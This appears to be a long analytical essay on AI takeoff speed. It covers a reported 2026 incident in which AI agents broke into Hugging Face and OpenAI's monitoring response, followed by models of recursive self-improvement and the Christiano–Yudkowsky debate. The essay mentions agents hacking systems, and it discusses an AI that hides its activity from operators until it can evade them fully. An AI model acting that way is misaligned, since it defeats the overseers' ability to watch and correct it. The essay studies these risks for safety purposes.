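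OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*) and changed some of its practices. It paused one important kind of training for two weeks. By August 20 it had restarted many of the less risky training runs, but its largest planned run remained on hold. The Ukrainian news report Сизов (2026), *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*, gives these details and describes a new monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within thirty minutes of worrying activity.

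By November 18 OpenAI was monitoring its models in most uses, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company had also learned that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

This looks like the cycle of accident and repair in the hopeful argument, and it took only a few months. But OpenAI's representatives told reporters in August that the new measures were not a direct response to the break-in. They attributed the measures partly to the hacking abilities of a forthcoming model, Astra, and to the general pace of progress.

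An earlier warning had failed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months beforehand that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Acting on the warning would only have taken time, but the company apparently did not want a delay.

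It is also unclear whether the changes dealt with the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses hard tasks that gave the models no safe way out and gaps in the safeguards for internal tests. METR, the evaluation group that employs two of the investigators, wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs encouraged such behavior and whether a company's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. That is quick enough for a soft takeoff, but in a hard one the company might replace the model several times before the investigators finished.

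Politicians reacted too, though not only to the break-in. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of them called for new AI safety rules in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI would get out of control. The resignation was easier to put in a headline than the break-in, even though it damaged no computers.

The investigators were also lucky that the agents, as Thompson notes, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and often spelled out their reasoning. More capable agents might say less. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Christiano had raised a related worry in 2019. If companies become good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and the next failure people notice could be too large to survive.

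The break-in gives the hopeful argument some support, because a harmful but survivable accident led a company to tighten its safeguards. But it does not show that companies will listen to warnings before any damage is done, or that alarmed governments will adopt rules.

### Hurrying toward a slow takeoff

OpenAI had a particular interest in whether people learn from accidents. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. The preference for short timelines seems odd at first, because a slow takeoff that began in 2050 would last just as long and leave more time to prepare.

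It may not be possible to both delay AI and keep its takeoff gradual. If companies stopped developing AI for ten years while factories kept making better chips, the first company to start again could use ten years' worth of new computing power at once, and its AI might improve very suddenly. Researchers call this unused computing power an overhang. Developing AI early uses new chips as they become available, which keeps progress steadier. It also means takeoff happens while companies can still coordinate fairly easily.

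The argument also assumes that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Researchers can experiment on powerful systems only once those systems exist, and lawmakers tend to regulate what they can already see. As a rough calculation, suppose chips and algorithms contribute equally to progress, and a pause stops work on algorithms for six months while chips keep improving. When work resumes, the better chips make up about half the lost progress, so people gain six months now and lose about three during takeoff. The pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now.

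The main objection is that no company can choose a slow takeoff. A company can choose to build AI sooner, but how fast AI then improves depends mostly on the technology. If the technology allows a hard takeoff anyway, hurrying loses years of preparation for no benefit. Governments could also reduce the overhang directly by limiting chip production. Chipmaking depends on a few factories and a fragile supply chain, which makes it easier to slow down than software research.

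Critics also have reason to be wary of the argument because its recommendation is what an AI company would want to do anyway. This does not make it wrong, but outsiders will want better evidence before they accept it. The argument also depends on people using the time during takeoff well. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would become less able to act over part of that time.

### The crux with a higher soft-takeoff risk

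Suppose these arguments lead Ana to raise her estimate of the risk in a soft takeoff from 5% to 30%. She still puts the risk in a hard takeoff at 50%. As before, the numbers are invented. If she gives a hard takeoff a 10% chance, her total risk is

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 30% = 32%

If she raises that chance to 60%, it becomes

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%

With her old figure, the same change raised her estimate from 9.5% to 32%. She would support an international pause if the total risk were above 20%, so she now supports one in both cases, and would even if she thought a hard takeoff was impossible.

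Ana now puts the risk at 30% in a soft takeoff and 50% in a hard one, so speed can change her decision only when her threshold lies between those figures. She wants to act at either speed, but speed could still determine whether she supports a more drastic measure. For example, if she would accept a complete ban on advanced AI research only when the total risk was above 35%, she would support the ban once she gave a hard takeoff more than a 25% chance.

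The type of danger also affects which measures would help. A six-month halt to training might give researchers time to find a dangerous fault, but it would do little to stop companies from replacing their staff with models they already have.

Nobody has shown that 30% is the right figure. Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument about leads, and Christiano acknowledged that any precise picture of a catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control, which is easier than estimating how likely that is. Still, their argument and Christiano's account together make an estimate of 5% look rather confident.

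If the risk in a soft takeoff is close to 30%, there is a case for Smith's view that the intelligence explosion may be the wrong frame for discussing AI safety. He formed this view while following the arguments over whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. In Ana's new calculation, raising the chance of a hard takeoff from 10% to 60% adds ten percentage points to the total risk, while ruling out a hard takeoff would still leave a 30% risk.

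Recursive self-improvement could be dangerous even if it ran slowly. Narayanan, who doubts that an explosion is close, argues that people stay in control partly because AI still depends on them for the parts of a job that are hard to specify. By his reasoning, that protection could fail if AI research became a closed loop with no people in it. He thinks such a loop is arguably a better target for regulation than superintelligence or training compute.

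*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published a week after Smith's essay, suggests that people can disagree about an intelligence explosion and still want similar things. Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50% to an explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave it around 20%. Erdil doubts that AI could get ten years of progress out of a fixed supply of chips in six months, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

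Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that the world needs a workable plan either way. They also agreed that if superintelligence requires a global treaty, antagonizing China is a mistake. Kokotajlo helped write such a plan, *AI 2040*. Under the plan, according to Lawfare, the United States and China would be extremely open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race.

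Ana's figures show how such an agreement is possible. If the risk in a soft takeoff is 5%, a 20% chance of a hard takeoff gives a total risk of 14%, and a 50% chance gives 27.5%. Those totals fall on opposite sides of her threshold for a pause. If the risk in a soft takeoff is 30%, the totals are 34% and 40%, both well above the threshold.

Erdil would probably reject both sets of figures, since he does not expect AI to kill everyone and thinks it is too early to pause. Patel says another important crux between Erdil and Kokotajlo is how well AI systems will treat people once the systems greatly outnumber and outthink them. The two discussed how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. A slower takeoff would give them more time to find out how AI systems will treat people, but it would not make the systems treat people any better.

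## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

An intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips, which Erdil thinks unlikely, would require AI to improve its own software many times over, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner. In 2026 several researchers tried to work out what this would involve and how close AI is to doing it.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers, each about as productive as a human one. One of them finds a method that does the same work with half the computing power, so the same chips can now run 20,000. The larger team finds the next improvement sooner, which lets the company run an even larger team. The company could instead use an improvement to make each AI researcher more capable.

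Most versions of the argument assume the number of chips stays fixed, because a new chip factory takes years to build while a company can change its software in a day. Software here means everything about an AI except the hardware, including how it learns, what data it learns from and how efficiently it runs.

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, wrote reluctantly that he now expects AI to take over AI research from end to end. This would not guarantee the intelligence explosion Good predicted. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, each new machine could be better than the last but take longer to build.

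### The basic equation

Economists have a standard equation for research, and it applies to software fairly easily:

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *E*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*)

*S* is the level of the software, measured by the useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power. *E* is research effort, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The number *a* describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If *a* is 0.5, they improve it only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The number *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, once a team's software is twice as good, the team improves it at half the old percentage rate.

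While people do the research, *E* depends on how many of them the company hires. Once AI does it, better software means more AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *S*. With a new constant, the equation becomes

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *S*^(*a* − *b*)

Researchers usually compare *a* and *b* as a ratio, *r* = *a*/*b*, which measures the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is smaller.

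Suppose *a* is 1. If *r* is 2, then *b* is 0.5, and each doubling of the software takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, then *b* is 2, and each doubling takes twice as long.

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third doubling | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months |
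| Fourth doubling | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Total improvement after 18 months | 4-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |

When *r* is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that all of them, however many there are, fit into

6 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 20 months

Taken literally, this means infinitely good software before the end of the second year. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The equation could still describe a large part of the rise before something it leaves out gets in the way. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, equal to 1 + *a* − *b*, but his *r* also passes 1 exactly when *a* passes *b*.)

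### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can't observe *a* and *b* directly, but they can roughly estimate the ratio, *r*, from past progress. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort keeps growing, the extra effort must be just offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use rough figures in which the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort both triple each year, so their *r* is 1.

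*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates 1.07, based mainly on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. It also lists several earlier estimates.

| What the estimate is based on | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, from a separate study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
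| Mainly the cost of running AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Every range except the one for language models includes values above and below 1. If *a* is 1, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last when *r* is 0.83, and about 28% less time when *r* is 1.89.

The data behind these figures are weak. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency in Tadepalli's sources range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold, and the figures on staff growth cover a different period from those on efficiency. Better data would help, but Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion will or will not happen, because the returns could change later. He would still treat a high measured return as evidence.

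### Diminishing returns

Skeptics such as the philosopher David Thorstad, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, and Naam object that research runs into diminishing returns. They have good evidence from other industries, since steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, according to Cunningham and colleagues. AI researchers have also already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data, and can't make them again.

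But the equation already accounts for diminishing returns through *b*. A better tractor does not help anyone design tractors, so agriculture has needed more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. Better AI systems can themselves work as AI researchers, and progress accelerates if their number grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems.

Naam estimates that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

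Cunningham and colleagues also find that the loop is too weak at present, but by a smaller margin. They ask how much one gain in AI capability contributes to the next. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

(returns to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability gained as software improves)

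They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. Returns to research are about 1, as above, and making software about 2.7 times as efficient raises its score by about 6.5 points. To pass the test, each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

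Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. This is below the threshold even using the engineers' estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high.

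Their model, cited in a chart in Naam's post, helps explain the difference between the two results. If the loop were five to ten times too weak, then in that model those 16 points would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. The estimated distance to the threshold depends mostly on how much one believes the engineers.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point keeps growing, the loop could become strong enough soon. The estimated loop would also be stronger if the calculation included money, because a company can sell better AI and spend the revenue on chips and data, although this takes longer than changing software.

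### Experiments and scarce chips

An AI researcher might have an idea in seconds but need weeks of computing time to test it. If a company ran a hundred times as many AI researchers without buying more chips, each would have at most a hundredth as much computing power for experiments.

The effect of this shortage depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. A larger team might choose its experiments more carefully, design ones that need fewer chips or learn more from each result. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. When *σ* is above 1, researchers and chips are substitutes, and extra researchers remain useful even if the number of chips is fixed. When it is below 1, they are complements, and beyond a certain point extra researchers achieve almost nothing. When it is 0, the company needs them in a fixed ratio, like drivers and trucks.

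Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case requires for an explosion with a fixed number of chips:

- If *σ* is above 1, *r* has to be greater than 1, as in the basic equation.
- If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* has to be higher. For example, if chips and researchers contribute equally to research, *r* has to be greater than 2.
- If *σ* is below 1, *b* has to be negative, which means that ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved.

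Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because, if it held, a human team of constant size could cause an explosion without help from AI.

They also tried to measure *σ*, using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies gave each employee far more computing power. This suggests that computing power and researchers can substitute for each other. The estimate of *σ* was 2.58, well above 1.

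However, AI models also grew much larger over the same period, so an experiment that resembled the best current model needed more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, which counts how many nearly full-size experiments a company can run, and got an estimate of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which experiments and researchers would be perfect complements.

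The companies' behavior is consistent with both explanations. A company that bought a thousand times as much computing power per researcher might have been replacing human thought with computing, or it might have been running the same number of experiments, each much larger.

The data cannot show which story is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computing that year on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Using the wrong fraction would matter little if the true fraction stayed constant, but could distort both results if it changed. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing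 prices differently, their estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, just below the boundary between substitutes and complements.

People who expect an explosion can reply that researchers don't have to test every idea at full size. If an experiment a thousand times smaller gives the same answer, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power that one full-size experiment would use. Companies already rely on small experiments, and AIs that do research might become better than people at predicting which results will hold at full size.

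Evidence that many past improvements worked only at large scale counts against that reply. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations to see how much each one helped. Tadepalli reports that the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. The rest depended on increasingly large training runs, so a company with a fixed number of chips could not assume that past progress would continue.

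Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less discouraging explanation. Companies were buying more chips every year, so researchers had little reason to look for improvements that helped small training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for such improvements and find them. This is reasonable, but the last decade gives little evidence of how many exist.

### Tasks that resist automation

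AI might be excellent at writing research code but poor at choosing which problem to work on. Tadepalli's model treats research as many tasks, all of them necessary. It separates capability (the share of those tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (how much work AI gets done on them with a given amount of computing power).

An intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do to both improve quickly enough. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot take on new tasks, people still have to do the rest, which holds up the whole project. A company whose AI takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more work.

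The model also gives a limit on how much research a company could do even with unlimited AI labor:

maximum research = human research × (1 − share AI can do)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* describes how well progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, research can increase at most about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it can do 90%. The limit rises so steeply partly because people freed from the automated tasks can concentrate on the others. With a *σ* of 0, the limits would be twofold and tenfold.

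Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is taking on new tasks by tracking the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still required people. The calculation assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. That is often true of programming, but an experienced researcher may need only a minute to see that a project is not worth doing, and that judgment might be harder for AI than coding that would take a person a week.

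If the assumption holds, capability is improving more than fast enough. Its returns are 3.45 and those for efficiency are 1.07, and both have to exceed 1. Because the data are so uncertain, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible values. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs, though Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the runs, and better data on how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result.

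In the model, lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion, because the central estimate is so close to 1. A government that wanted to slow AI down might therefore get more from limiting efficiency gains than from limiting capability gains. But the model makes an explosion look easier by leaving out the chips that experiments need, and harder by leaving out AI whose research judgment is better than any person's.

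Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, is more pessimistic about work that needs human judgment. The argument follows Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a computing job gets when many processors share it. If a fraction *p* of the work can go to *N* AI agents and people have to do the rest, the project becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

times as fast. With people doing 5% of the work, a thousand agents make the project just under 20 times as fast, and a million agents barely improve on that. People also have to check what the agents do. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. In Liang's model, better agents reduce the human work in a project of a given size, but a project twice as large still needs twice as much of it.

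The argument is weakest in assuming that people will always have to do a fixed share of the work. If that share falls from 5% to 1%, the limit rises from 20-fold to 100-fold, and if it falls to zero, the limit disappears. Liang thinks the argument is most likely to fail if agents learn to do new kinds of work partway through a project, which current agents do only to a limited extent. Automatic tests would also help reduce the human share, and much of AI research consists of trying to improve a number that a computer can measure.

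AI's uneven abilities could still make progress come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues consider software with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Once that part needs very few resources, the software's total resource use stops falling until AI learns to improve the other part. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

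AI might also improve rapidly at the kinds of work that go into building better AI without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. An AI company's systems could then improve quickly at programming and mathematics while remaining fairly poor at running a school or negotiating a contract. Such an AI might still discover a better way to learn, which would turn narrow progress into general progress.

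### Many copies working in parallel

Situational Awareness describes a scenario in which a leading laboratory goes from a few hundred researchers to the equivalent of more than 100,000 times as many. How much this speeds up research depends on *a*. Research becomes about 300 times as fast if *a* is 0.5, but only ten times as fast if it is 0.2, because most of the AI copies get in each other's way or repeat each other's work.

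Tadepalli doubts that having more researchers can always make up for their being less skilled. Standard economic equations imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which is hard to believe.

METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People had already competed to do this, at a labor cost of about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but once those were gone, after a few thousand dollars' worth of work, they made almost no further progress.

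These limits apply to running more copies of the same AI. A company could instead make each copy think faster, which avoids some duplication because a fast researcher knows the result of one experiment before planning the next. The company could also train a more capable AI that finds ideas the previous one missed.

Even poor returns would allow a large burst of progress at the start. Suppose software doubles every six months with human researchers, *a* is 0.5 and *r* is only 0.5. The company then switches to AI researchers all at once, which multiplies its research effort by 100. The next doubling takes about 18 days. Each later doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, until the pace is back to one every six months. By then about 13 months have passed and the software is 100 times as good, compared with about 4.5 times at the old pace.

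Progress could therefore be extremely fast for one year even if *r* is below 1, although the acceleration would not sustain itself. The example leaves out the shortage of chips for experiments, and real companies hand over their research to AI gradually, so some of the gain comes earlier and more slowly. Still, an *r* of 0.8 would not guarantee enough time to react.

### How short each round can get

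In the basic equation, software improves continuously, but AI companies improve it in rounds, since they have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that most modelers underestimate its importance.

His clearest example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and finish the next in one year, then six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. This works only because each round takes half as long as the one before. If every round takes at least a month, for example, there are at most 12 a year, and growth cannot become infinite however much each round achieves.

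Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that a round of AI self-improvement can take. An AI might redesign its own tools in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. He expects the quickest of these loops to run out of improvements unless the slower ones also make progress.

The intelligence explosion Ord considers most plausible has three phases. AI research speeds up as machines take over more of it, until the time between AI generations is about as short as it can get. Progress then continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally it levels off. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data might cause this leveling off long before AI reaches the limits of intelligence itself. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

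In Ord's view, even a steady tenfold speedup that never accelerated again could be dangerous.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) explains why Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he thought it was probably most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve any problems in a high school competition, but by autumn 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the field, in 88 hours.

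Ord has argued that this success is lopsided, because AI is starting to automate proofs but there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research, where a company mostly cares whether a new method produces a better model, not why it does.

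He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, published in 2017. Researchers had already been using its central idea, attention, in other designs. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier. If many advances are like this one, a persistent AI that knows the whole literature could find them quickly.

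One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is choosing what to measure. An AI that optimizes for a bad measure will learn to score well on it without becoming more useful. Patel answered that good measures exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could even test whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

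Wu also pointed out that AI needs suitable data, which Cunningham and colleagues list as a possible bottleneck. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers had learned to filter it and to generate more of it artificially. Patel thinks an AI that was good at machine learning could do both, so the finding doesn't necessarily support Wu.

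He makes a good case that AI can find many of the ideas. The comparison is weaker for testing them, because a computer can check a finished proof cheaply, but a new training method may need an expensive experiment. Patel says his own study used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000, and it was tiny by an AI company's standards. For AI research to take off as mathematics did, small experiments would have to predict the results of large ones, and Whitfill and Wu's two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether they do.

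## Whether capabilities arrive gradually or in a jump

If AI contributes a little more to AI research every year, people will have time to notice before an intelligence explosion begins, but they may have no warning if it contributes almost nothing until somebody makes a crucial discovery. Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued about this at length, including about whether nuclear reactors and the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors are precedents for a sudden jump.

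### Christiano's argument for gradual progress

The case that Christiano made in 2018 has three main steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will be almost as useful, so it will already transform the world.
3. People will see AGI coming and invest heavily, so they will find most of the large, cheap improvements early.

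In the third step, Christiano argued that nobody would skip the weaker AI. If a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, then six months earlier somebody would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world, because the owner would collect six months of enormous profits. A rival country could likewise spend less and gain a large military advantage before the stronger AI existed.

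In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage and then debated it with Christiano. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted the first step, that a slightly worse AI will come before the dangerous one, but thought it proved very little. The team that built the first working nuclear reactor had one that could almost sustain a chain reaction only about an hour earlier. A slightly worse AI is useful as a warning only if it comes well before the dangerous one, and the first step does not establish how long people will have.

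### Technologies with a threshold

Yudkowsky mainly disputed the second step. He argued that an early technology can contain 95% of the ideas in a later one but have less than 10% of its effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also thought a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations is almost worthless.

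A feedback loop can have a threshold too. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits causes some average number of others to split. If that number is 0.999, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over ten thousand rounds, while at 1.001 it grows by about the same factor. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from mediocre to excellent at improving itself just as abruptly.

However, reactors change abruptly partly because each round of the reaction takes a tiny fraction of a second. If each round is 1.001 times the size of the last, the reaction takes 693 rounds to double. If each round were a month of AI development, one doubling would take 58 years. To surprise people in the same way, AI would have to go well past the threshold in one step or get through its rounds very quickly.

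An AI's behavior could also change suddenly while its abilities improve smoothly. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has a good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would probably catch it, but a slightly better AI that can hide everything no longer has that reason.

Christiano replied that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If people take a year to double the quality of AI, he saw no reason to expect AI to contribute almost nothing until it could do so in ten seconds. He expected an AI that could improve explosively within a day to come years after one that could do so within a month, and by then the slower AI would already have improved explosively.

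In a follow-up conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky found that the two sides were closer than they sounded. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky thought takeoff might take a couple of years, not necessarily two hours, which was roughly what Christiano expected. Both men agreed that an AI needing two years to take off would come before one needing two hours, but they disagreed about how long before. Christiano roughly guessed that the time needed would halve every year. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, and the slower AI would have finished taking off long before then.

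The time to an explosion can be halved only if it is finite, and below the threshold in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy it is infinite. Christiano's guess therefore assumes that early AI systems could improve themselves without limit if people gave them long enough, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky disputes.

### Large gains in crowded fields

Yudkowsky also doubted that competition would already have claimed most of the large gains. He said inventors often succeed because they try something others have overlooked. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top human player at the board game Go in 2016. Other companies were spending billions on better software at the time, but no other team of that size with as much computing power was building anything like it.

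Christiano accepted that progress can jump in small fields. Very few people had tried to build good Go programs before AlphaGo, so a large company could improve on their work quickly. He thought of AI as an industry rather than an innovation like AlphaGo. Innovations tend to start small and unimportant, and by the time they matter, many people are working on them and progress is steadier.

Christiano still had to admit that the jump was bigger than he had first said. DeepMind put AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by who beats whom. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years' worth of progress in about five. During the conversation, he raised his estimate of how far AlphaZero was ahead of schedule from five years to about ten.

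The distinction between an innovation and an industry is useful, but it depends on how broadly people define the field. AI as a whole is one of the most crowded fields in the world, yet only five people may be working on a particular training method. If that method suddenly succeeds, a gradualist can say afterwards that the relevant field was small. Christiano's argument is more reliable when applied to broad goals that many companies already spend heavily on, such as automating programming.

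He considered the atomic bomb about the most extreme plausible case. The United States accounted for roughly 35% of the world's munitions spending when it built the bomb, and the Manhattan Project took years and cost the equivalent of tens of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky thought the first dangerous AI might be an odd prototype that cost much less.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favorite evidence for a jump in intelligence is human evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships.

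Natural selection did not separately prepare humans for skills like metallurgy, which nobody on the savanna needed. Yudkowsky argued that brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people happened to be general enough for everything else. Because evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he reasoned, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee's brain must have brought a huge range of abilities. He thinks AI researchers could stumble on a similar change.

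About seven million years of intermediate steps separate humans from chimpanzees, but that is a small fraction of the roughly 500 million years that animals have been evolving. People have been working on AI since the 1950s, so if the two histories ran at the same relative pace, AI would go from chimpanzee to human level in about one year. The blog post that makes this comparison calls it "very very unlikely and forced", but it shows how a process can have many intermediate steps and still be over too quickly for world output to double beforehand.

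Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science. Chimpanzees that were slightly better at designing tools or passing on knowledge had little advantage over other chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both went unused for a long time. The blog post compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies, by contrast, are paying for useful intelligence from the start, so they should take each easy improvement as soon as it appears.

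Yudkowsky conceded that deliberate research should follow a somewhat different curve from evolution, but he thought Christiano had only given a reason why the past might not repeat. Human brains still show that general intelligence exists and that a small change can produce it. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine could be one such change away, even if thousands of people are looking for it.

Christiano's answer is good enough that the chimpanzee comparison should not count for much as a forecast. But his reasoning also implies that an AI's ability to hide its motives or escape from its operators could jump while its usefulness improves smoothly. He wrote that features of a technology which nobody is trying to improve "change rapidly all the time". AI companies try to make their systems useful, and customers do not pay for these other abilities.

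### Regulation and the economy

Yudkowsky also argued that regulation would keep AI from changing the economy much before a takeover. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that could design one in an hour would hardly help. He expected that cities that ban people from building more houses would not let robots build them either. He thought the company whose AI ends the world might already have the technology for a true self-driving car but still be a few years away from regulatory approval.

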